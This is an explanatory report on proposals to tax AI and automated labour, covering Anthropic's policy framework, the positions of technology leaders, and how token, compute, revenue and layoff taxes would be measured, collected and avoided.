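The framework gives no example of such a rule. Congress might require longer notice of layoffs, limit how many jobs a company could cut in a year, or stagger the release of new AI tools. It is also unclear whether the rules would bind the employers that use AI, the developers that sell it, or both. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web page that introduces the framework, mentions only incentives for firms in this context, not regulation.

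The same reasoning supports a compulsory tax over a voluntary one. A developer that gave up 3% of its revenue while its rivals gave nothing would have to charge more or earn less. Anthropic writes that voluntary action can't replace a government response that holds every company to the same standard. It is also studying what it can do alone. McCrory said at a Harvard forum on September 23 that his team was testing whether the company could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He did not know whether it was possible.

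### The taxes in Tier 3

Tiers 1 and 2 contain no new taxes. Their programmes would draw on the general budget, apart from wage insurance, which might cover its own cost. Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the measures it recommends, and has committed $200 million to research on them.

Anthropic's case for new revenue in Tier 3 starts with how long people would need support. In a sudden slump, a government can borrow to support incomes and repay the debt when growth returns. If millions of people stay out of work while the economy booms, the support has to continue, and the United States may enter that period already running a large deficit. Like OpenAI, Anthropic also worries that tax revenue will lag behind the economy as income shifts from labour to capital.

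Anthropic then writes: "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario." It names four candidates that could provide the money:

- **A higher capital gains tax.** Amodei's June essay and OpenAI's paper both include this one.
- **Broad consumption taxes.** The value-added tax in the 2025 options paper is an example.
- **Levies on the use of AI, measured by tokens, compute or revenue.** Amodei's 3% tax would be the revenue version. The choice of measure matters when prices change. If the $20,000 service fell to $10,000 for the same work, a levy on revenue would halve, while a charge per token would stay the same as long as the model used as many tokens.
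- **"Digital dividends" funded by taxes on the digital sector.** The idea comes from Ioana Marinescu, an economist who advises Anthropic. Empiricrafting, a newsletter that interviewed her, describes the dividend as a cash payment to a broad share of the population. The dividend itself therefore spends money, and the tax on the digital sector raises it. Depending on how Congress defined that sector, companies that had automated nobody's job might owe the tax.

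Anthropic doesn't rank the four. It notes that broad taxes are simple but imprecise, while mechanisms tied to displacement are better targeted but harder to run.

The company's later modelling suggests that Tier 3 would require an extraordinary boom. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, published in September 2026, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that, in the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%. Total pay would therefore be almost exactly what it would have been without AI.

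Income from capital would be about 80% higher. Total taxes on wages would roughly hold up and taxes on profits would grow, but revenue would still fall as a share of the economy. Some people would still lose their work, and even in this scenario the cost of supporting them would be the main reason for new taxes. The government would have more money than it would without AI, but perhaps not enough to cover that cost.

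### Firmer or more cautious?

Anthropic has become more cautious about tax. The 3% proposal specified a base and a rate. The October 2025 options paper gave no rate for taxes on tokens and compute, but included them in its moderate scenario. The June 2026 framework moved them to its most extreme tier, as two of several possibilities. Under the options paper, Congress would have reason to consider a token tax if unemployment rose to 12%, which is within the range Amodei predicted in 2025. Under the framework, the same rate would put the country in Tier 2, which includes longer benefits and limits on the pace of displacement but no new tax.

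Amodei's 3% was only a suggestion in an interview, qualified with "perhaps", whereas the framework is the company's official position. Anthropic is also firmer than before in two ways. It now says that Tier 3 would require new sources of revenue, though it hasn't chosen any, and it supports regulating displacement at a level of unemployment the country has seen twice since 1980. The essay and the framework differ little on tax, though Amodei names fewer options in the essay and sounds slightly more willing to use them.

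Anthropic is no longer committed to the 3% figure, but Fortune (2026) still quoted it in September, in an article about a bill in Congress to tax AI tokens.

McCrory then gave the token tax a different purpose at the Harvard forum, describing it as a way to discourage companies from adopting AI too much, like a tax on carbon or tobacco, according to 赵 (2026), in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, a Chinese account of the event. The comparison rests on the idea that a company that automates a job doesn't pay for the harm to the person who held it. *Anthropic首席经济学家：AI或让劳动收入占比暴跌*, from the same news site, 华尔街见闻, adds that he thought the idea needed more research.

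The framework, by contrast, treats levies on AI use only as a source of revenue. A tax meant to discourage AI use, as tobacco taxes discourage smoking, would need a rate far above 3%, which adds only $600 to the price of the $20,000 service. To protect jobs, it would also have to start well before unemployment passed its historical peak.

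## Do other AI companies and technology leaders agree?

Mostly they don't. The heads of the other large AI developers have either argued against a tax on AI or said little about it. One exception is the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, who has proposed a levy on AI companies, but to fund culture rather than compensate for lost jobs. The clearest support comes from people who don't run AI developers, including Bill Gates, two investors and the head of a search company.

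| Position | Who | When | Proposal or view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the use of AI | Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | 2017, August 2026 | tax robots, and since 2026 also tokens |
| | Arthur Mensch, Mistral | March 2026 | levy on AI revenue in Europe |
| | Mark Cuban, investor | May 2026 | up to 50 cents per million tokens |
| | Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo | by June 2026 | 10% on token charges |
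| Tax capital in general | Vinod Khosla, investor | March 2026 | tax capital gains like wages |
| Add no tax on AI | Elon Musk, xAI | April 2026 | federal cheques, with no tax named |
| | Palmer Luckey, Anduril | May 2026 | a token tax would help foreign rivals |
| | Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | May 2026 | no income tax for the lower-paid half |
| | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | August 2026 | AI will create jobs overall |

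### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google doesn't appear to have taken a public position on taxing AI or automated work. The closest thing to one is an interview with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reproduced on the transcript site Versolexis. He said he expected AI to be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, and that better-paid jobs would eventually replace the ones that disappeared, as happened after earlier inventions. To spread the profits, he suggested that pension funds or national wealth funds could buy shares in the big AI companies. He also wanted people to think about how to redistribute gains that reach only a few, and mentioned infrastructure as one way, but he didn't mention a tax.

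In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most capable models. It would deal with safety, not support for displaced workers. He also asked what new economic models people will need and said that technologists alone shouldn't answer. The next month he handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

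Microsoft's position is less clear. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, talked in 2025 about a future of "universal basic provision", in which intelligence replaces money as the currency, Windows Central reported. That describes what people might receive but not who would pay for it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a 2017 speech at Harvard that the country should explore a universal basic income and that people like him should pay for it. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* lists him and Musk among those who have dreamt of paying for such an income with a compute tax, but gives no date or quotation for Zuckerberg. Meta itself seems to have no stated view.

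### Nvidia and xAI expect growth

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. He rejected Gates's tax on tokens and robots in a television interview in August 2026 (Pringle, 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). He does not oppose all taxes, and in January he said he was "perfectly fine" with a proposed California tax on billionaires (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says He’s ‘Perfectly Fine’ With Billionaires Tax*).

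He argues that Gates is wrong about what companies do with their savings. Most companies want to grow, he says, so when they become more productive they invest more and hire more people. He accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs, but expects a net gain in employment "at a scale that we have never seen", partly because data centres need electricians and plumbers.

In the example of the $60,000 worker and the $20,000 AI service, Huang would expect the employer to spend much of its $44,590 saving on expanding. Total employment could rise if the new work needs people, but if the AI service can do that work too, the company can grow without hiring anyone. Past growth is a weaker guide than Huang suggests, because earlier machines could rarely do the new jobs that growth created. He also has a commercial interest, since any tax that made AI more expensive to use would probably reduce demand for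 Nvidia's chips.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, expects mass unemployment but proposes no tax. In a post on April 17, 2026, he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He argued that this would not cause inflation, because the goods and services produced by AI and robots would far exceed the growth in the money supply. He seems to mean that the government would create the money instead of raising it.

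Musk gave no amount, but paying $30,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $8 trillion annually. The Congressional Budget Office expects the federal government to collect $5.6 trillion in 2026. Creating $8 trillion every year without inflation would require output to grow faster than it ever has in the United States. Musk's argument might hold in an economy growing that fast, but it doesn't cover the years before then, when some people have lost their jobs and goods are still scarce.

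### Mistral's levy for culture

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, proposed in the Financial Times on March 20, 2026 that companies selling AI models in Europe pay a levy on their revenue, "reflecting their use of content publicly available online". The money would go into a central European fund for new content and the cultural sectors, according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026). One report put the rate at between 1% and 5%, which Mistral did not confirm. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* reports that Mensch suggested 1% to 1.5%.

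Mensch's levy would have much the same tax base as Amodei's 3% token tax, but he was trying to address developers' use of other people's writing, pictures and music to train their models. In return for paying the levy, developers would no longer be liable for training on material from the web. The fund might pay an illustrator who had lost commissions to AI, but not a displaced accountant.

American and Chinese companies would owe the levy on their European business too. Mensch complained that European developers face fragmented rules while American and Chinese rivals train under permissive copyright law or none, so Mistral would gain from a single rule for everyone.

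### Gates's tax on robots and tokens

In Delaney's *Bill Gates* (2017), an interview for the news site Quartz, Gates described a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work a year, on which the government collects income tax and Social Security tax. If a robot does the same work, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". Gates speaks as a founder and philanthropist. He left Microsoft's board in 2020, and the company has not taken up his idea.

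Under 2026 rules, a single worker on that salary generates about $11,500 a year in federal tax, of which $7,650 is payroll tax and roughly $3,800 is income tax. Gates wanted the government to spend the money on work that people do better than machines, such as looking after older people and teaching smaller classes. He was also willing to slow automation temporarily so that governments could learn which programmes helped the places it hit hardest. He recognised that robots would be hard to define, and questioned what to call a restaurant's self-ordering system.

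In August 2026 he repeated the idea in a long essay and extended it to AI tokens. He wrote that employers pay payroll tax when they hire someone but can usually write off the cost of a robot at once, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He is right about payroll tax, but the write-off matters less than he implies, because employers also deduct wages from their profits straight away. Immediate deduction mostly puts the robot on the same footing as the worker, and the payroll tax then favours the robot.

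Gates gave no rate for his proposed tax on tokens and robots. The tax would slow the move away from human labour "a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, according to a passage reproduced in Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax*. An example in *Guest essay*, an abridged version of his essay, suggests the slowing effect would be small. Gates worries there about a worker on $20 an hour who loses a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. Charging the robot the full 15.3% payroll tax on the worker's wage would raise its cost to $13.06, while the worker costs the employer $21.53. The tax would have to be $11.53 an hour, more than the robot itself costs, to make the two equal.

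That may be why Gates also proposes that society make some jobs "Human Reserved", permanently or while AI phases in over years or decades. Reserving a job protects it no matter how cheap robots become, which a modest tax can't do.

He wants the tax to spare purely beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper. This would be difficult with a tax on tokens, because a hospital might use the same model to read scans and to replace its billing clerks, and the developer counting the tokens would have to know which were used for each task. Congress could exempt hospitals and schools altogether, but then the tax would no longer protect the clerks.

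Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the robot tax "protectionism against progress" in 2017. Robert Seamans of New York University argued that companies would buy fewer robots, slowing growth, and that hiring and pay would also suffer where robots help workers instead of replacing them. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens* (Pringle, 2026) reports both responses. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the robot industry, said the idea would solve a problem that does not exist. Gates now concedes that the tax is not optimally efficient, but says that critics overlook the value of work itself and that faster innovation will make a little inefficiency affordable, which is close to Amodei's argument in June.

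Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who was the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, agrees with part of the proposal. He told ABC News that a tax on robots that replace workers made sense, but that "taxing tokens is like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", according to Good Morning America.

### A token tax now

Gabriel Weinberg runs DuckDuckGo, a search company that would pay a token tax as a customer of AI developers. He suggests in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* that the leading developers add a surcharge to their token prices, for example 10%. The money would go into a fund outside the normal budget, reserved by law for displaced workers.

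Weinberg's plan differs in leaving Congress to decide later how to spend the money. He argues that nobody yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest or when, so designing the benefits now means guessing. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, starts with detailed benefits and adds taxes only at extreme unemployment. Weinberg's plan would have money ready when displacement peaked, though a later Congress could repeal the law that protects the fund.

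Weinberg compares his 10% surcharge with the payroll tax that employers pay. The federal rate is 7.65%, so he may be counting unemployment insurance taxes as well. But the surcharge would raise less than the payroll tax, because the AI service costs much less than the worker. The surcharge on the $20,000 service would have to be about 23% to match the $4,590 in payroll tax that the employer used to pay on the job.

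In May 2026 Mark Cuban proposed that commercial AI providers pay a federal charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reported. He expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first, which could reduce the federal debt or help workers. His main argument, though, was that the charge would push companies to use fewer tokens and so ease the strain that data centres put on the power grid.

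Cuban's charge is a fixed amount per token, so it would raise the price of cheap models by a larger percentage. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that costs $5 per million, the same as Weinberg's surcharge. It would add 50% at a price of $1 and 2% at $25. This is odd for a measure meant to reward efficiency, because cheap models often use less computing power per token.

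### The case against taxing tokens

Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence technology company Anduril, replied that companies already have enough reason to be efficient, because tokens cost money. He called Cuban's proposal "just a tax on American companies" that would make foreign models more attractive, as quoted by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. He also warned that the government would have to build a system to track all AI use and punish people who failed to report it.

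Luckey is right about efficiency, at least for expensive models, where 50 cents changes little. His point about foreign models depends on whether the law would also tax foreign companies' sales to American customers. If it didn't, a customer choosing between an American and a foreign model, both priced at $5 before the tax, would save about 9% by choosing the foreign one. That difference would matter most if the models were about equally good.

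The worry about tracking seems overstated for American providers, which already count tokens to bill their customers. It is more justified for foreign services, because the government would have to find out who was using them.

Cuban would also exempt open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and AI that runs on personal devices. He meant to protect innovation, but the exemptions would also encourage companies to avoid the tax at home by switching to untaxed models.

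Dave Friedman, a newsletter writer, also objects on the basis of token prices, which he says have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. If the price of a $5 model fell at that rate for one more year, it would be 2.5 cents per million tokens, and a 50-cent tax would be 20 times the price. A percentage surcharge like Weinberg's avoids that problem, though its revenue falls with prices. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, rejects the token altogether as a unit to tax.

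### Khosla would tax capital instead

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, would not tax AI itself. He proposes taxing capital gains from any business at the same rates as wages and using the money to end federal income tax for people earning under $100,000. He estimates that people who earn more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains tax (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*).

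That estimate covers who would pay the higher tax on gains, but not whether the tax would raise enough. It would have to replace the federal income tax that Americans earning under $100,000 pay, which is about $350 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of all federal income tax.

The plan would save the $60,000 worker about $5,000 a year. It would not protect the job, because the employer would still pay $64,590 for the worker or $20,000 for the AI service. But if AI replaced the worker, the Treasury would lose only the $9,180 in payroll tax, since there would be no income tax to lose, and the corporate tax in the example would bring in about $10,400. The budget would come out slightly ahead overall, though Social Security and Medicare would still lose the payroll tax.

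Jeff Bezos proposed a similar tax cut for lower earners, but without the tax on capital. In May 2026 he told CNBC that the bottom half of earners should pay no federal income tax, and that doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). The bottom half pays only about 3% of federal income tax, so his version would cost far less than Khosla's but also do far less to replace lost wages.

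Khosla opposes the California proposal that Huang is relaxed about, a one-off 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. He thinks it would raise money once but permanently damage the state's tax base. He expects Congress to reform the tax system before 2040, but he also thinks AI could automate 80% of current jobs by 2030. By his forecasts, the reform could come up to a decade after those jobs have gone.

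## How would a tax on automated labour be measured and collected?

Most proposals so far name something to tax, such as tokens or robots, but don't explain how a tax inspector would work out the bill. The taxes most closely tied to lost jobs depend on facts that only the employer knows. Sales and electricity use are much easier to check, but they are only loosely connected to jobs. Five designs cover most of what companies and legislators have suggested.

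| Design | Who pays | What officials measure | Who can check it | Main ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on layoffs | employer | jobs cut because of automation | labour department, from employers' reports | give another reason, or stop hiring |
| Limits on deductions | buyer of the equipment | cost of automation equipment | tax authority, from existing returns | rent AI as a service |
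| Compute tax | data centre or its customers | operations, server time or electricity | cloud and electricity companies | compute abroad |
| Charge per token | AI provider | tokens sold | cloud companies, from usage logs | redefine the token |
| Percentage of AI revenue | AI provider | sales of AI services | tax authority, from invoices | bundle AI with other products |

### A levy on layoffs

An employer that replaced people with AI would pay the government for each lost job. In the running example, an employer cuts a $60,000 job and buys a $20,000 AI service. Congress might make that employer keep paying the job's $9,180 a year in payroll tax for three years, a total of $27,540. The employer would save almost $134,000 over the same period, so the levy would raise money without preserving the job.

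This design targets displacement most directly, but it is one of the hardest to check. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three Oxford researchers who favour token taxes, rate its auditability as low in *Position*. Companies often have several reasons for cutting a job. If a company buys an AI service in March and dismisses its bookkeeper in October after a poor summer, it can blame the dismissal on the AI service or on the poor summer, and an inspector has little evidence beyond the company's own account.

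Representative Sara Jacobs co-introduced a bill that would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, and four senators from both parties want closer tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Those reports would cost an employer very little. If each one led to a tax of $9,180 a year, the employer would have a strong reason to attribute layoffs to something else, such as a seasonal slowdown.

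Employers could also avoid the levy honestly, by not replacing people who resign or retire. A new accountancy firm that relied on AI from the start would owe nothing, even if it took its customers from a firm that had to pay. Congress could instead charge companies whose payroll fell relative to their sales, since employers already report wages to the tax authority. That would avoid disputes about employers' motives, but it would also charge a company that had only raised its prices.

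### Limits on deductions

American companies can deduct the full price of new equipment from their profits in the first year. On a $100,000 robot, this cuts corporate tax by $21,000. If Congress made the company spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would still save $21,000, but in yearly instalments of $4,200. At an 8% cost of capital, the delay would cost the company about $2,900, roughly the same as a 3% tax on the robot. Denying the deduction completely would cost it the full $21,000.

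The tax authority already checks deductions, but it would struggle to decide which equipment counts as automation. A robot arm probably does, but so might a forklift or a payroll program. Irwin and colleagues also rate this design as hard to audit.

It also misses rented AI. The employer in the example buys no equipment and deducts the $20,000 as a running cost. If Congress disallowed that deduction, the employer would owe $4,200 more in corporate tax, enough to cover the $3,800 the government loses on the job. But inspectors would have to decide which of a company's software subscriptions had replaced people.

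Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner would both end the immediate deduction for data centres, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. An inspector could apply this rule by recognising a data centre, without having to work out whose job its computers do. The Tax Foundation objects that neither plan covers data centres abroad, so investment might move there. The change would also have little effect at first on a developer that is losing money, because it has no profits to deduct the cost from.

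### A compute tax

Officials could measure computing power by the operations chips perform, by server time or by electricity use. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training models or running them. Irwin and colleagues therefore accept that a tax on operations may be easier to audit than a tax on tokens.

They object that the number of operations is a poor measure of the work AI does. Suppose a developer finds a way for its model to write the same website code with half the operations. The model replaces just as much human work as before, but the tax falls by half. This is a problem if the tax is meant to replace lost revenue from wages. If the aim is to relieve the power grid, a more efficient model should be taxed less.

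In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of tax designs, Carnegie Mellon University researchers Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest a percentage tax on purchases of data-centre computing. Unlike a token tax, it would cover the training of models as well as their use. Large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres, because computing they don't buy has no purchase price to tax. To include them, Congress would have to charge a fixed amount per unit of computing.

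One advantage of taxing electricity is that utilities already meter it. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports. Raising that much would mean taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, including electricity used for video streaming and bank records as well as AI. If the AI provider in the example spent $1,500 of its $15,000 costs on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would add about $190 a year.

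Data centres can also move. A country that taxes computing within its borders gives companies a reason to do it elsewhere, and their customers may never notice.

### A charge per token

Providers already count tokens for billing, so a fixed charge on each million tokens looks easy to collect. But token prices are falling rapidly, an objection Dave Friedman raised to Mark Cuban's charge. Suppose the employer's $20,000 service uses 2 billion tokens a year at $10 per million, and the government charges 10 cents per million. If the price then falls to 5 cents per million, the charge becomes twice the price of the tokens.

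| | Price of $10 per million | Price of $0.05 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 2 billion tokens | $20,000 | $100 |
| Charge of $0.10 per million | $200 (1%) | $200 (200%) |
| Tax of 1% of the price | $200 (1%) | $1 (1%) |

The percentage tax stays at 1% of the price, so it raises only $1 on the cheaper service. If the customer responds by using 200 times as many tokens, the bill returns to $20,000 and the percentage tax again collects $200. The fixed charge per token would then total $40,000.

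Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, so a two-hundredfold fall in a year is within its range. The price of matching the model GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The prices customers pay probably fall more slowly, because many customers move up to newer models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase and kept Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would be 5% of that price.

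Congress could reset the charge every year, but if prices fell as fast as in the example, a charge set at 1% of the price in January would reach about 14% by July and 200% by the next January. Resetting it every week would effectively make it a percentage tax.

### What counts as one token?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum doubts that officials could define the base of such a tax. "What counts as one robot?" he asked in an interview with Bloomberg Government, and he raised the same doubt about tokens. If a warehouse had one computer controlling 50 mechanical arms, a tax per robot would depend on whether an inspector counted one machine or 50.

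Tokens are easy to count, but the company that owes the tax decides what a token is, because each developer designs its own tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. The same text takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages, according to a summary of Dave Friedman's objections in The AI Daily Brief. Customers who write in those languages would pay more tax for the same work.

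A developer could also redesign its tokenizer so that common phrases count as one token. If a report that used to take 1,000 tokens now takes 500, the developer can double the price of each token and charge the customer the same amount. A fixed tax per token would then raise half as much. Changing the tokenizer usually means retraining the model, which is expensive, so few developers would do it to avoid a 1% tax, but most would to avoid a 200% tax. Developers could also stop selling tokens and charge for each finished task.

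### A percentage of AI revenue

Under a tax on revenue, such as the 3% tax Dario Amodei has suggested, the provider would report its AI sales and pay a percentage of them. The tax wouldn't depend on how the company counts tokens. The tax authority could check the report against the invoices that business customers use to claim their own deductions.

An obvious way to avoid a tax on AI revenue is to bundle AI with other products. Suppose a company sells office software for $30 a month and an AI assistant for $20. With a 3% tax on AI revenue, it owes 60 cents a month per customer. If it sells both for $50 and values the assistant at $5, it owes 15 cents, and the customer pays the same as before. Congress could require companies to divide the $50 in proportion to the products' separate prices, but that works only if the company still sells the assistant separately.

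Representative Greg Casar's bill, introduced in August 2026, would tax the value of the tokens a company sells or its AI revenue, whichever is higher. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said the rule would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". The rule should also help when companies bundle AI with other products. If a company reports $5 of AI revenue from a bundled assistant whose tokens would cost $18 at its usual prices, the tax falls on $18. The rule is weaker where a company sells no tokens, because officials would have to estimate the tokens' value. According to Osmonbekov, the revenue measure also includes some transactions with affiliated companies, which limits a developer's ability to sell cheaply to its own subsidiary.

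A company might also claim that a product isn't AI. Faivre and Cen warn that companies would respond to any technical definition by making small design changes that put their products just outside it. One of their suggestions is to tax anything a company markets as AI. That would discourage exaggerated claims, but companies that could sell their products without the word "AI" would probably stop using it in their advertising.

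### Collecting at the point of sale

Irwin, Wu and Barez would add a percentage to what a provider charges for tokens, so at a 10% rate the provider would owe 10 cents on a $1 sale. Each country would collect the tax on sales to customers within its borders, so Greece or Argentina could tax the use of models that run in American data centres. Small providers would be exempt. Although they call this a token tax, it is a percentage of revenue, so it would still work if prices fell or a provider changed its tokenizer.

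They are more worried about false reporting. Only the developer can see everything its model does, and it could understate the tokens in an answer, leave out the hidden ones that the model uses for reasoning, or secretly run a cheaper model than the customer paid for. Their solution draws on compute governance, the idea that governments can oversee AI through the companies that own the chips. The cloud company running the model would check the developer's figures in up to three stages:

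1. **Compare the records.** The cloud company logs the tokens each model handles, and the tax authority compares these logs with the developer's report.
2. **Charge an average.** If the count is unreliable, the developer pays tax on the typical usage for that kind of model. The idea comes from Norway, which taxes oil companies on standard prices.
3. **Look inside.** If that fails too, the developer has to show an independent auditor how the model generates its answers.

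Researchers do not yet know how to do the first two reliably. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that for now the tax would need the third, which developers are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets. The checks are also less independent when one company owns both the cloud and the model, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on the combined company, which would then be checking its own figures.

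Many of these measures may be unnecessary if the tax is charged on customers' bills. A developer that understates its tokens still has to account for the money it received, and ordinary tax inspectors know how to look for unreported sales.

A larger problem is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another, including the $20,000 service. The employer could therefore replace the worker without paying any token tax.

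The exemption makes economic sense because it stops the tax from building up along a supply chain. Without it, if a software company pays 3% on $10,000 of tokens and its customer pays 3% on the $20,000 product made with them, the total is $900, or 4.5% of the final price. The total would be higher with a longer supply chain. Korinek and Lockwood, writing for Brookings, likewise want to separate consumer AI services from AI that businesses use in production. In a country with a value-added tax, the government still collects when the employer's customers buy the finished product. The United States has no federal value-added tax, so the exemption would leave most automated office work untaxed.

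### AI that nobody sells

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers buys no tokens and pays no AI supplier, so neither a token charge nor a revenue tax applies. If an employer buys an AI service for $20,000 a year and could run such a model itself for $21,000, a 3% tax would raise the price of the service to $20,600, which is still cheaper than switching. A 10% tax would raise the price to $22,000, so the employer would save money by switching.

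Faivre and Cen think a low tax would not push ordinary companies into developing their own AI, because that is expensive. They are probably right about training a model from scratch, but downloading one is much cheaper, and many companies already do. Wossnig cites a venture capitalist's estimate that between a fifth and a third of the start-ups the investor's firm sees run on open weights, and that about four in five of those use a Chinese model.

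Rep. Greg Casar's bill would make the company that runs the model pay if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This closes the gap in principle, but it has the same problem as a layoff levy, because an inspector would have to show why the company's payroll had fallen.

Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models a core problem for their plan. They suggest creating an international register of advanced chips and using hardware that can report how it is being used, but neither exists in the form they need. A compute tax would handle self-hosted models better, because cloud companies can see how much computing their customers use, and electricity meters give an estimate for companies with their own large data centres. Neither method would detect a few machines in an office cupboard, so Faivre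 and Cen suggest pairing a tax on AI services with one on data centres.

Some companies sell the results of AI instead of AI itself. An accountancy firm that uses its own model to prepare tax returns earns accountancy fees, which are hard to classify as AI revenue. Only a general tax on profits or consumption would reliably include them.

### Foreign providers and a simulated economy

Palmer Luckey's warning about foreign models would be much weaker if Congress taxed all sales to American customers, wherever the provider is based. Faivre and Cen point out that many governments already collect value-added tax on digital services from the foreign companies that sell them. If a foreign AI provider refused to register, Congress could stop its business customers from deducting what they pay it. Losing the deduction on the $20,000 service would cost the employer $4,200, more than a 10% token tax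 would.

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, tested several taxes on foreign-owned AI in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The simulation has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and runs for 600 periods. Every payment by one party is income for another. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over office work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a markup, which leaves the country as a licence fee worth about 13% of national output.

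In the long run, ordinary corporate tax raised almost nothing, because businesses deducted the licence fee from their profits and competition kept their other profits low. A 15% tax on the income from robots raised 1.5% of output, and a 10% levy on the value of AI services, similar to a tax on AI revenue, raised 3.7%. The rates differ, so the taxes can't be ranked on these amounts alone. The robot tax did not reach the licence fee, where the lasting profit was.

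Wossnig concludes that a charge per token is a weak choice, because a token is a unit in the provider's own accounts and the lasting profit comes from owning the model. But Wossnig acknowledges that the simulation contains no tokens. It therefore didn't test what happens when prices collapse or companies redefine the token, and its evidence against token charges comes from how the other taxes performed.

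Wossnig found that, in a country that imports AI, moving servers abroad did not help the owner avoid tax. The levy still raised 3.7% of output when the share of computing done at home fell from 100% to 20%. This result follows almost automatically from the design, because the levy applies to AI used in the country, wherever the servers are. But when the owner could book part of its fee in a low-tax country, revenue from the full set of taxes fell from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. Wossnig therefore recommends combining the levy with rules against profit shifting.

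Wossnig accepts Luckey's objection for the United States, but supports this only with argument. The simulation does not compare American and foreign providers competing for the same customers.

The simulation did test another common worry, that the tax would destroy its own base. Wossnig raised the levy gradually from zero to 40% and let the owner respond by supplying less AI. Revenue kept rising, but output fell to about 78% of its level without the tax. Wossnig capped the economic damage in each period, so the result can't show that revenue would keep rising in reality. The size of the markup is also an assumption, and the simulation is best read as a comparison of tax designs.

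### Matching the tax to the harm

Faivre and Cen argue that Congress should first decide which harm it wants to address. If it wants to discourage an activity, the tax should fall as directly as possible on that activity. If it wants to share out the gains from AI, it can tax profits or revenue, even though these are a poor guide to who lost a job.

If automation reduces payroll tax revenue, the most natural replacement would be a payroll tax on AI, because payroll tax pays for programmes that displaced workers need. But an AI system has no salary to tax. A tax on unusually high profits uses figures that companies already report, though it would also fall on companies that had replaced no workers. A tax on businesses' use of AI targets displacement more closely and is fairly easy to measure, but it also taxes companies that use AI to help their staff.

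A tax on AI spending charges firms the same amount whether or not they dismiss workers, which is a serious problem if the tax is meant to protect jobs. If a hospital and an insurer each spend $20,000 on AI, and only the insurer dismisses anyone, both pay the same tax. The tax still raises money for displaced workers, as long as Congress reserves the revenue for them.

Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing the electricity and water that data centres use, because data centres strain local supplies. They think any tax may be wrong for some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, because companies could treat paying it as permission to cause the harm. They don't recommend a single design and expect that governments may need several at once.

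### Who bears the tax?

The company that sends the money to the government may not be the one that ends up poorer. Economists call the final division of the burden a tax's incidence, and it depends on how easily each side can walk away. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is

S / (S + D)

where S is the percentage by which sellers change the amount they supply when the price changes by 1%, and D is the same measure for buyers.

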